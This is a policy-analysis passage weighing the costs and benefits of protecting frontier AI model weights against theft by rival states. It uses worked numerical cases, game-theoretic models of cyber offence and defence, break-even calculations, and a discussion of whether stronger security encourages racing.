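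The attack's value is at least as uncertain. If a successful attack delayed the rival by one month instead of two, the unprotected programme's lead would be 8.27 months, less than the lead it would have had by spending the money on capability. Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused differ by much more than a month.

### Common errors

Averages can make a poor purchase look good. Packages A and B together add 0.90 months for $1.05 billion, but package A adds 0.70 of those months for only $50 million. An official who approves the two as a bundle may not notice that package B adds only 0.20 months for $1 billion.

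The same thing can happen with a single protection. If the firm in Gordon and Loeb's example doubled its spending from $41,000 to $83,000, it would save about $91,000 in total, which is still more than it spent. But the second $41,000 would save only $32,000, so the firm would lose $9,000 by spending it.

Averages also overstate the return on further spending on capability. The unprotected programme gains an average of 0.84 months of lead per billion dollars, but its next billion would add only 0.41 months. A planner who used the average would reject protections that add more lead than spending the same money on computing power.

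A planner can also easily count the cost of a protection twice. Package B's gain of 0.20 months already allows for the billion dollars taken from capability. A planner who rejected package B because another billion for capability would add 0.45 months would be subtracting that cost a second time. If the programme received an extra billion, spending it on package B would add 0.71 months, so package B would still be the better use of the money.

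Planners can also count benefits twice, by calculating the gain from fewer thefts and then adding a bonus for more productive capability spending. The formula already allows for the smaller share of that spending that leaks to the rival.

Overlapping protections cause a similar error. Suppose package B alone would lower the chance of theft from 40 to 15 per cent. Subtracting a further eight points for package A gives 7 per cent, but in the worked case the two together leave a 12 per cent chance, because package B would already stop some of the thefts that package A would stop. The planner should estimate each protection's effect with the others already in place.

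Caution can also distort the comparison if planners apply it unevenly. McGuire thought that military planners tended to underestimate the damage their own forces could do and overestimate the damage the enemy's could do, and that this led both sides to spend too much on offence. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by using pessimistic figures for its security and optimistic ones for its next training run. It should compare the two using its best estimate for each, then repeat the calculation with low and high figures for both.

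## How the comparison changes when the rival responds

The worked case treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. A real rival that can no longer steal model weights over the network may bribe an employee instead, and one that suffers an attack may strike back. Either response can change which plan is best.

### Substitution and retaliation in the worked case

Suppose the rival tries other routes and still succeeds in half of the thefts that new protection would have stopped. Package A (secure boot, code signing and key management) then lowers the chance of theft from 40 to 36 per cent, instead of to 32. Packages A and B together, which add an isolated facility and staff vetting, lower it to 26 per cent instead of 12. Suppose also that attacking the rival brings a 30 per cent chance of losing a month to retaliation.

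| Plan | Lead if the rival does nothing | Lead after the rival responds |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8.40 months | 8.40 months |
| Package A | 9.10 months | 8.74 months |
| Packages A and B | 9.30 months | 8.22 months |
| Attack, no protection | 8.57 months | 8.27 months |

Package A still beats no protection, but the plan with both packages falls from first place to last. The programme pays the full billion dollars for package B and works 10 per cent more slowly, whether or not the rival finds another way in.

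Package A is worth buying unless the rival regains about 97 per cent of what the package blocks. Adding package B stops being worthwhile once the rival regains more than about 14 per cent. Using the same share for both probably undervalues package B, because a programme that also vets its staff and isolates its buildings leaves fewer other routes open. If the rival regained half of what package A blocks alone, but only a quarter of what the two block together, the plan with both packages would give 8.76 months and be slightly ahead again.

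Retaliation matters even more to the attack option. Without protection, the attack added only 0.17 months, so a 17 per cent chance of losing a month to retaliation cancels the gain. With both packages in place, a 7 per cent chance cancels it. Iran's conduct after Stuxnet suggests that a planner should not assume the chance is that low.

The share a rival regains is a guess. Four models of conflict between attackers and defenders of computer systems help show what that share depends on, but none measures it.

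### Hoarding a software flaw or fixing it

A government agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can either tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it against a rival. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two states that use the same software.

Neither state knows whether the other has already found the flaw. If either discloses it, both score zero. A state that hoards a flaw its rival hasn't found gains 1, and the rival loses 1. If both hoard the same flaw, the gains and losses cancel out. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also suffers social harm, because criminals can use it too.

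The table gives a state's average score when the two are equally skilled and the social cost is 0.2.

| | Rival hoards | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Hoard | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Disclose | −0.30 | 0 |

Hoarding gives a state the better score whatever its rival does, so both hoard and each scores −0.20, although each could have scored zero. Once the social cost rises above a third, one state discloses and the other hoards. Both disclose only if the social cost is as large as the advantage from holding the flaw alone. If the states differ in skill, the less skilled one is more likely to disclose.

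In a second version of the game, the states go on to attack. Mutual disclosure is then never stable, and a state that expects to strike first always prepares to attack.

The result depends heavily on how likely the rival is to find the same flaw. With Moore and colleagues' scores, two equally skilled states both hoard flaws at any social cost up to 0.82 if the chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent. The limit falls to 0.33 at 50 per cent and to 0.05 at 90 per cent. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft flaws from 2002 to 2004 that found a rediscovery rate of about 8 per cent, a rate low enough to favour hoarding.

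In the model, attacks always succeed and nobody retaliates, so it probably makes hoarding flaws look better than it is. The model applies to flaws in chips or software that both countries' laboratories use. An agency that keeps such a flaw secret leaves its own country's model weights exposed to any rival who finds it. The model has little bearing on most of the protections a laboratory might buy, because secure boot on the laboratory's own servers does nothing for its rival. Moore and colleagues suspect that military commanders underestimate the harm to society, which would lead them to hoard too much.

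### What happens when both sides spend more

A rival might respond to better protection by spending more on attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask whether the attacker or the defender gains when both budgets grow. For software, they count the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not:

> Expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

N is the number of flaws in the system, A is the number the attacker finds, and D is the number the defender finds. Neither A nor D can exceed N. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort.

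For a system with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Extra spending by both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found about half the flaws. So a laboratory near the top of the table that raises its security budget may end up less safe if its rival matches the increase.

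The laboratory should still spend something on fixing flaws, because each fix is worth more when the rival spends more on attack and finds more flaws. If the rival finds three of the ten flaws, each further flaw the laboratory fixes removes 0.3 usable flaws on average. If the rival finds eight, each further fix removes 0.8.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, and they give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

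- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- A defender who spends enough can cover every point.
- At lower spending, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack succeeds only if it succeeds at some point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and get in each other's way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if missiles and interceptors increase at the same rate, the number of hits rises in proportion. If ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 1.5 hits on average, twenty against twenty produce three. Their example is a warship, but a data centre has much the same problem. A state that expects missile strikes on its data centres shouldn't assume that spending enough on interceptors will eventually make the data centres safe.

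The average number of flaws also understates the danger to an owner who could lose everything in one break-in. If each side finds nine of ten flaws at random, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of having found the one the defender missed. That chance stays high until the defender finds nearly every flaw.

Murphy and Stone object that real systems keep changing. New features, new staff and even security fixes can introduce flaws, so a laboratory that updates its software every week may never reach the bottom of the table. They also point out that the result is of little use to organisations that barely invest in defence. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Even a careful laboratory may depend on suppliers like these, and a rival shut out of the laboratory could attack them instead.

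### Attackers who adapt to the defences

A rival can also spend its money on defeating a particular protection. Bono models a contest in which both sides invest in AI tools, and gives this formula for the chance of a breach:

> q = q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δDs)]

Here q₀ is the chance before either side invests, and D is the defender's investment. The attacker's investment raises h, the general strength of its attacks, which starts at 1, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. The last term, s, measures how much useful information the defender has about attacks.

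Bono then compares what the next unit of investment does for each side:

> R = h′(1 + δDs) ÷ (hδs) + |δ′|D ÷ δ

The terms h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests more. When R is above 1, the attacker's next unit of investment changes the chance of a breach by more than the defender's does. The second part of the formula is the attacker's extra return from wearing down existing defences, and it grows with D.

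For example, let h, δ and s all equal 1, with h′ at 0.2 and |δ′| at 0.1. With no defence in place, R is 0.2, so the defender's next unit achieves five times as much as the attacker's. With D at 3, R is 1.1, so the attacker's next unit achieves slightly more than the defender's. Most of this rise occurs because later units of any defence in this model prevent fewer breaches than earlier ones, whether or not the rival adapts. Adaptation accounts for 0.3 of the 1.1.

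Falling returns don't mean that the defender should spend less, because a worn-down defence leaves more risk for the next dollar to remove.

Bono's formula can replace the guess about substitution in the worked case. The next table starts with the original chances of theft, then halves the effectiveness of the protections, and finally also makes all the rival's attacks 50% stronger (h = 1.5).

| Rival's response | No protection | Package A | Packages A and B |
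|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.40 months | 9.10 months | 9.30 months |
| Halves the effectiveness of protection | 8.40 months | 8.78 months | 8.80 months |
| Also strengthens its attacks | 7.50 months | 7.90 months | 8.27 months |

Package B adds almost nothing in the second row but 0.37 months in the third. A protection becomes less valuable when the rival learns to get round it, but more valuable when the rival gets better at attacking in general, because that improvement does the most damage to an unprotected programme. A planner therefore needs to know which kind of improvement to expect as well as how much the rival will spend.

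R also depends on the number of ways into a laboratory. If a defender has to spread a fixed team of analysts over ten entry points, and nothing the team learns at one helps at the others, R before anyone invests is ten times as high as with one entry point. If everything the team learns at one helps fully at the others, R doesn't rise at all. Halfway between these extremes, it is only 1.8 times as high. A laboratory that already monitors its network, staff and buildings separately may gain a good deal by having one team monitor all three.

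Bono argues that companies may also spend too much on their own defences, because protecting one company partly diverts attackers to its competitors. If a thief fails at one American laboratory but steals an equally good model from another, the first company has avoided a loss but the country has not. Sharing information about attacks helps everyone, so companies tend to do too little of it. Bono bases these arguments on standard economics and has not proved them within the model.

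Bono expects a well-funded state attacking a valuable target to respond to stronger defences by changing tactics rather than giving up. This supports including substitution in the worked case. But the formula can't supply the number, because Bono has no data on how quickly attackers wear down defences and doesn't measure investment in dollars.

### When the defender can make an attack not worth trying

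In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study a defender who chooses its protection first and an attacker who sees that choice before deciding how hard to try. The model is called Stackelberg because one side commits before the other moves. Both sides search for the same flaw. Nothing happens if the defender finds it first, but if the attacker does, it gains access and keeps it until the defender repairs the system.

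The defender can pay to find flaws faster or to repair a compromised system faster. The attacker gives up when:

> Finding rate × repair rate ≥ v × r ÷ c

The attacker's access is worth v per unit of time, and each unit of its effort costs c and finds flaws at a rate r. When the defender's finding rate times its repair rate is below this threshold, the chance of a compromise is one minus the square root of (finding rate × repair rate ÷ threshold). If that product is a quarter of the threshold, for example, the attacker succeeds half the time.

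In the model, the defender can always deter attacks by spending enough, but deterrence may cost more than the attacks would. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, both rates start at 1, the threshold is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time the attacker has access. The best choice depends on the cost of raising each rate by one unit.

| Cost of improvement | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Finding costs 2 or more, and repair costs 6 or more | Buy nothing and accept the attacks |
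| Finding costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less | Buy just enough to deter the attacker |
| Anything else | Improve one or both, and accept some attacks |

They then set the cost of finding at 0.6 and the cost of repair at 1.2, and vary the attacker's costs. The table gives the defender's total cost, which includes its spending and expected losses.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Defender can improve only finding | Defender can improve both | Result |
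|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 6.57 | 4.10 | Attacks continue |
| 0.25 | 5.73 | 3.71 | Attacks continue |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 2.58 | Attacker gives up |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | Attacker gives up without any new spending |

In the top row, paying for faster repair cuts the defender's total cost by 38 per cent, from 6.57 to 4.10. The chance of a compromise falls only from 79 to 73 per cent, but each compromise lasts less than half as long. Deterring the attacker would cost at least 7.80, nearly twice as much as tolerating attacks and repairing the damage faster.

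The benefit of faster repair depends on what the attacker wants. Any reduction in the time an attacker has access hurts a saboteur or a spy, but it doesn't hurt a thief who has already copied the weights. Faster repair therefore helps against theft mainly when copying is slow, for example because the laboratory limits outbound data so tightly that a thief needs months.

Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. Their model also assumes that the attacker can see how good the defences are, which may be far from true. They prove separately that a defender who keeps finding and fixing flaws in an unchanging system will eventually fix them all, if the fixes last and every flaw has some chance of being found. If the system keeps growing, as it does when a laboratory keeps giving its models new tools, the defender may eventually stop every particular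 attack without ever reaching a point where no attack would work.

### What carries over to competition between states

States, like the attackers in these models, choose their methods after looking at the target. That is a good reason to assign a lower benefit to any protection that leaves an easy alternative open. A state will also probably persist longer than a criminal. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the threshold for deterrence rises in proportion to what the attacker stands to gain, and a state that believes its security depends on frontier AI has a great deal to gain.

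Other parts of the models are poorly suited to a race for a strategic technology. The models average over many small contests, which makes sense for software flaws because they are numerous and often quick to fix. But a single theft may decide a race for a strategic technology, and the owner can't take back a stolen AI model. States also have methods that no model of software security covers, including recruiting a rival's employees and bombing data centres. A government that makes cyberattack impossible may leave its rival with only the more dangerous options.

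None of the four models includes a rival that responds by building faster, and this is their biggest omission. In Bono's model, an attacker can only invest in attacks. A real rival that can't steal an AI model can buy more chips and train its own, which shortens the owner's lead without any break-in.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models states choosing how heavily to arm. It finds that they do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when offence has a middling advantage, because they need large forces to deter attacks and any wars are large too. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. If something similar holds for AI, a modest improvement in security could leave both sides worse off than either very weak or very strong security would.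 But the model is about armies, and nobody knows which of these cases AI security most resembles.

### Does better security encourage racing?

Protecting model weights could also make states race harder. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is short and losing does little lasting harm. Better security lets the winner keep its advantage, so both sides have more at stake in the race.

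Suppose the winner of a race between two states gains 100 and the loser loses 100, unless the loser steals the technology, in which case both end up with zero. If the chance of theft is 40 per cent, a state expects 60 if it wins and −60 if it loses, so winning is worth 120 more than losing. If both states improve their security enough to lower that chance to 12 per cent, the difference rises by almost half, to 176. If only one state does, the difference is 148 for both. One state's better security therefore gives both states the same extra incentive to race.

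This effect counted as a benefit in the worked case because the programme kept more of what it built. It may still harm the world as a whole, particularly if a faster race leaves less time for safety work. Better security can also help a laboratory hide its progress, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that hidden progress makes racing more attractive.

However, poor security also creates pressure to race. A leader that expects its model to be stolen has to keep moving to stay ahead. One with a secure lead of eight months could spend three of them on testing and still be five months ahead. But it might use the time to extend its lead instead, because security makes a careful pace possible without giving the leader a reason to choose it.

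Security also matters to any agreement to slow down. Two states might agree to stop at a certain level of capability, but a third party that stole one of their models could reach that level and continue past it. Even without an agreement, weak security puts dangerous models in the hands of terrorists and criminals, who are outside the race and whom neither state can easily deter. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for model weights partly for this reason.

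The argument about racing also depends on theft having a large effect on how fast states and companies build. Companies earn money from a better model as soon as they release it, so they would want to release it early even if a rival were certain to steal it a few months later. Better security will speed up the race only slightly if sales drive most of it, but the effect could be much larger if governments come to believe that the winner will dominate the loser. In that case the comparison with armies also fails, because a strong defence of territory makes conquest harder, whereas a well-guarded AI model might make it possible.

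The argument is a weak reason to leave weights unprotected and a better reason to combine protection with limits on the race. It also affects how much protection one programme should buy. In the original worked case, package B added 0.20 months beyond package A, so the gain would disappear if an isolated facility alarmed the rival into finishing six days sooner. Package A added 0.70 months, or about three weeks, compared with no protection, and a rival is much less likely to change its plans because a laboratory has started checking signatures on its servers.

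## When the cost of protection can be left out of a plan

The programme in the worked case should buy package A even if the price doubled, so a planner doesn't need a better estimate of the price and could leave it out of the decision. The same is true of any cost when no plausible value of it would change the decision.

Leaving out a protection's cost doesn't imply that the protection works. Secure boot in a mode that blocks nothing is cheap but useless. Leaving out the cost also doesn't imply that the threat is small, because costs matter more when the threat is small. Suppose a theft would cost a firm $1.4 billion, and a protection would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, the protection saves an average of $70 million a year, and it hardly matters whether it costs $2 million or $5 million a year. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the protection saves an average of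 $3.5 million a year, so it is worth buying at $2 million but not at $5 million.

Protection can have a large downside that doesn't change the decision to adopt it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that strict security will slow AI research a lot, but calls this "a minimal price" for companies whose technology might cause extreme harm. The two claims are consistent if the harm avoided is much larger than the progress lost.

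Planners can leave out the cost of a protection when it clearly wouldn't be worth buying even at a much lower price. Antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's outputs to hinder copiers, would have to delay them by twelve months to justify the $1.2 billion cost estimated earlier. At half that cost, it would still have to delay them by six months, which is unlikely if they can repair most of the damage with further training.

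### Forecasts and budgets

A strategic forecast can leave out costs that wouldn't change its conclusions, but a budget has to include them. Someone has to pay the $50 million for package A even if the figure didn't affect the decision to buy it.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, describes a race through 2027 between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. His tables estimate how much sabotage slows each company, but not how much each is slowed by its own isolated networks and divided teams. In April 2027, AI makes research five times faster at OpenBrain and four times faster at DeepCent. If security slowed OpenBrain alone by 20 per cent, the two would be equally fast, so the omission could matter. DeepCent also tightens its security earlier in the scenario, which would offset some of this effect. By December the multipliers are 1,000 and 200, and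 OpenBrain would remain faster unless security slowed it by at least 80 per cent.

Security frameworks often omit costs, but that isn't evidence that costs are unimportant. RAND's framework for protecting know-how, for example, describes what each level of security would probably require and leaves each organisation to do its own cost-benefit analysis.

### Break-even calculations

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used break-even calculations to assess defences against another attack like those of 11 September 2001:

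> Net benefit = chance of attack × loss × reduction in risk − cost of protection

They didn't know the chance of an attack, so they worked out how high it would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost:

> Break-even chance = cost of protection ÷ (loss × reduction in risk)

The table shows their results for an attack that would cost $50 billion.

| Measure | Cost per year | Reduction in risk | Break-even rate of attack |
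|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier at the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 5 percentage points | About one in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | About one in 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 a year |

Doubling the barrier's cost would raise its break-even rate only to about one attack a century, so someone who expects an attempt every few decades can ignore its price. The cost of air marshals is decisive. Even if they were twice as effective and the loss were twice as large, they would be justified only if there were more than one attack every two years.

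The answer also depends on which other protections are in place. Stewart and Mueller estimated that, with barriers installed and twice as many armed pilots, keeping all the air marshals instead of a quarter of them would cost $900 million more a year and lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. If a successful attack caused $50 billion in losses, there would have to be about eighteen attempted attacks a year for the extra marshals to break even.

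They acknowledge that their estimates of effectiveness are uncertain and argue that many terrorists adapt poorly. A state trying to steal an AI model will probably adapt much better, so the model's owner should count only the reduction in risk that remains after the state has adapted.

UK government appraisers call this kind of break-even point a switching value, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) covers it together with sensitivity analysis. The calculation is useful for AI because it shows which estimates need more work. If the overhead of confidential computing were 2 per cent, the laboratory with 20,000 servers would pay $40 million a year for it. If a theft would cost the laboratory $1.4 billion and the protection halved the chance of one, the protection would be worth buying when the annual chance of theft was above 5.7 per cent. With an overhead of 13 per cent, the protection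 would cost $260 million a year and the break-even chance would be 37 per cent. The range suggested earlier for the chance of theft was 5 to 30 per cent, so the laboratory can't decide without measuring the overhead.

### Five tests

A planner can decide whether to leave out a cost by asking these questions in order:

1. Would the cost have to be many times larger to reverse the choice?
2. Does it arise under every option, so that it cancels?
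3. Has the owner already spent the money?
4. Does the protection spare the scarce resource, such as researchers' time or accelerators?
5. Does the total stay small when the planner adds up all such measures?

Planners can usually leave out immediately any costs that cancel out or that the owner has already paid. A cost that merely looks small must first pass the checks on scarce resources and on the total.

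The margin needed to leave the cost of protection out of a plan depends on how wrong similar estimates have been. One of the anti-tamper contracts described earlier fell from a proposed $35 million to $12.5 million, so a planner might want a margin of at least five times for work of that kind. Measured overheads for confidential computing ranged from 1 to 41 per cent, so even a tenfold margin would be too small for an estimate taken from someone else's test.

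### The tests in the worked case

Package A (secure boot, code signing and key management) is estimated to cost $50 million, but the programme would still be better off with it than with no protection if it cost up to about $1.5 billion, 30 times as much. The gap between these two figures stays wide under most of the other assumptions tried earlier.

| Assumption | Break-even price of package A | Multiple of $50 million |
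|---|---|---|
| Original case | $1.5 billion | 30 |
| The chance of theft starts at 30%, and package A lowers it to 24% | $1.1 billion | 21 |
| A theft removes half the lead | $930 million | 19 |
| The rival regains half of what package A blocks | $805 million | 16 |
| Package A lowers the chance of theft only from 40% to 39% | $210 million | 4 |

The planner can ignore the price in the first four rows. In the last row, package A is still worth buying, but an error as large as the one in the anti-tamper contract would use up most of the margin.

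The case assumes that package A doesn't slow work at all, and this assumption matters more than the price. A slowdown of about 7.7 per cent would cancel the package's advantage over no protection. In the earlier budget for secure boot, 300 engineers lost an hour a week, which cost $3 million a year in wages. If those engineers set the pace of the programme, losing one hour in forty would slow it by 2.5 per cent and shorten the lead by about 0.23 months, ten times the effect of package A's entire price. A planner should therefore find out whose time a protection takes before dismissing its cost as small.

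Package B, the isolated facility and vetted staff, is a much closer decision. It is expected to slow work by 10 per cent, and it stops being worthwhile if the slowdown exceeds about 12 per cent. The margin on price is also small, since the package should cost $1 billion and breaks even at about $1.4 billion. The planner therefore has to include both the slowdown and the price.

A slowdown that affects every plan equally doesn't change their ranking, because it shortens every lead by the same proportion. But an expense common to every plan can change the ranking, because it leaves a smaller programme to protect. If some unavoidable expense took $3 billion of the $10 billion budget, package B would no longer be worth buying.

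The programme can also leave out the cost of building the facility once it has spent the money. It should then compare only the costs and benefits of using the facility, which raises the highest acceptable slowdown from 12 per cent to about 16.5 per cent. If the slowdown is higher, it should leave the facility empty. An official who wants the facility can abuse this rule by starting construction early and then arguing that most of the cost no longer counts.

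### Secure boot at design and as a retrofit

A laboratory that orders new servers pays for secure boot hardware whichever ordinary server it chooses, so the hardware cost does not affect the decision. It still has to pay for engineering and key management. In the earlier budget, these and the other running costs came to about $6.7 million a year, with the initial $5 million spread over five years. Suppose secure boot halves the chance of a hidden sabotage that would cost $2.7 billion. Secure boot then breaks even if the chance of that sabotage is 0.5 per cent a year. This is a tenth of the 5 per cent assumed earlier, so the laboratory can leave out the cost when it decides whether to have secure boot.

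Security circuits also take up very little of a chip if designers include them from the start. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that run only with a valid licence, notes that one design for the random-number generator they need uses only 70 transistors. An AI chip has tens of billions. The generator is only one part of the off-switch, and most of the expense would be in designing and testing the whole switch.

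Whether a plan can leave out the cost of a retrofit may depend on what the work interrupts. If the laboratory can update its servers a few at a time, the cost may still be small enough to ignore. If the work stops a training run for two weeks, the delay costs $150 million, at $300 million a month. The expected loss from the hidden sabotage is $135 million a year, so even a perfect defence would take more than a year to prevent enough loss to cover the cost of the delay.

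### Poisoning that users notice and poisoning they don't

AURA, which hides false facts in a database and removes them with a key, added at most 14 per cent to the time authorised users' queries took. A researcher who makes 50 two-second queries a day would lose at most 14 seconds. The laboratory can leave that delay out of its plan, but it should still allow for the chance of losing the key, which would be rare but may do great harm.

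Altered outputs fail the tests because every customer gets them. Most of the $290 million a year estimated for CALA, the cheaper method, came from assuming that the firm would lose 5 per cent of its earnings as dissatisfied customers left. If it lost 1 per cent, the total would be $146 million, and the delay needed to repay it would fall from about three months to a month and a half. The firm would need to know how its customers respond before it could decide.

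### SL5 facilities

A planner may be able to omit the price of guards, shielding and background checks from a first comparison of SL5 facilities. The comparison still has to include the slowdown, because a 20 per cent slowdown made package B worse than no protection.

Some of the building cost may be left out of a plan. Thiergart and colleagues would apply different parts of the construction rules depending on whether a laboratory wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of methods. A laboratory that has already decided to guard its weights should count only the cost of the additional requirements when it considers guarding against sabotage and the theft of methods.

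Developers may give the slowdown from protection less weight as their models become more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which recommends security level 2 for models that could manipulate people, partly because stronger measures would substantially hinder innovation. For models that could automate AI research, the framework recommends level 4 despite this effect and says the whole frontier field must adopt it. A developer can reasonably let the slowdown decide only in the first case, because the expected loss in the second is much larger. But the level 4 recommendation depends on competitors accepting a similar slowdown, which a developer acting alone can't assume.

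### How small slowdowns add up

A measure that slows a twelve-month project by 1 per cent adds less than four days. A planner who considers it alone will probably leave it out. The total for n measures that each slow work by a share s is:

> Total slowdown = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Twenty measures that each slow the work by 1 per cent together slow it by about 18 per cent. A 12-month project then takes 14.7 months, and the extra 2.7 months cost $800 million at $300 million a month. The true total may be lower if some of the delays happen at the same time, or higher if each interruption breaks researchers' concentration.

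*Implications of the AI Security Gap* lists several ways that strict security would slow researchers. They would wait for approvals, run fewer kinds of experiment, have limited use of the newest models, consult fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. Morale might also suffer. If each of these six effects slowed work by only 3 per cent, together they would slow it by 17 per cent, well past package B's limit.

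Brundage thinks most security measures are tolerable individually but would be disruptive if introduced all at once, so companies add them gradually. This gives staff time to adjust, but it can also hide the total slowdown. If a laboratory adds one measure each quarter, and each slows work by 1 per cent, it will be working 18 per cent more slowly after five years without having decided to accept a slowdown of that size.

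Twenty measures that each slow work slightly can still be worth adopting if each prevents enough theft. In the worked case, with package A in place, a measure that slows work by 1 per cent has to lower the chance of theft by about one percentage point to be worth adopting. If each of twenty such measures lowered it by only half a point, a planner who ignored the slowdowns would approve them all. Together they would cut the chance of theft from 32 to 22 per cent, but they would also shorten the programme's lead from 9.10 months to 8.17.

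The planner should keep a running total of the costs left out and compare it with the gap between the chosen plan and the next best. Package A would still beat no protection after seven further 1 per cent slowdowns that prevent no theft, but an eighth would cancel its advantage.

Spending adds up in the same way. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, found that extra US domestic security spending in the decade after the 2001 attacks exceeded $1 trillion. According to their abstract, quoted in Washington Monthly, this spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square to be cost-effective. A total like this can't show which measures were wasteful. Assessed separately, the cockpit barrier would easily be cost-effective, but the air marshals would not.

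### Small sums with long lead times

A planner who leaves out a small cost may also leave out the deadline for spending it. Suppose a laboratory must spend $2 million this year to specify security features for its next chips, or wait two years for the following generation. If the features would halve an expected theft loss of $140 million a year, missing the deadline would cost the laboratory an expected $140 million over the two years.

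Time may also be the main constraint on SL5. In a 2024 poll at an AI security workshop, reported by Dean, 15 of 27 participants doubted that a whole frontier AI project could reach SL5 in under six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority and gave it more than $100 billion. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The poll covered only workshop attendees and the post's estimate is rough, but both suggest that a larger budget later can't make up for lost years. A forecast that leaves out the cost of this work should still include its start date.

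### Cheap measures in place of effective ones

Measures with negligible costs are easy to approve, so a security programme may fill up with them. Suppose a programme that already has package A can add either a $1 million measure that lowers the chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points or a $100 million measure that lowers it by five. The cheaper measure prevents twice as much theft per dollar but adds only about six hours of lead, compared with 0.40 months, or twelve days, for the expensive one. If the security team has time for only one, it should choose the expensive one.

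The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked possible projects separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, but neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security guidance ranked first. The library may well be worth its small cost, but a laboratory that paid for only the most cost-effective projects could still leave its weights exposed to a capable state.

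### Treating a visible cost as decisive

Planners also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a protection because its cost is easy to see, even though it would prevent a far larger expected loss. Stewart and Mueller put the cost of fitting cockpit barriers to every US airliner at about $200 million, which sounds like a lot for something that might never stop an attack. Spread over the twenty-year life of the aircraft, the cost is $13.5 million a year, which one attack in two centuries would justify.

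A slowdown hurts a laboratory immediately. Brundage observes that a damaging breach is a concern for later, and people aren't good at planning for the long term. A manager whose performance depends on this year's release has even less reason to consider a loss that may come after he has left.

A high price can be a particularly poor reason for a large programme to reject a protection. If the budget in the worked case were $40 billion instead of $10 billion, package B would be worth buying even at $5.5 billion, so the programme could largely ignore its $1 billion price. But the largest slowdown the programme could accept would rise only from 12 to 15 per cent, so its managers would still have to measure the slowdown.
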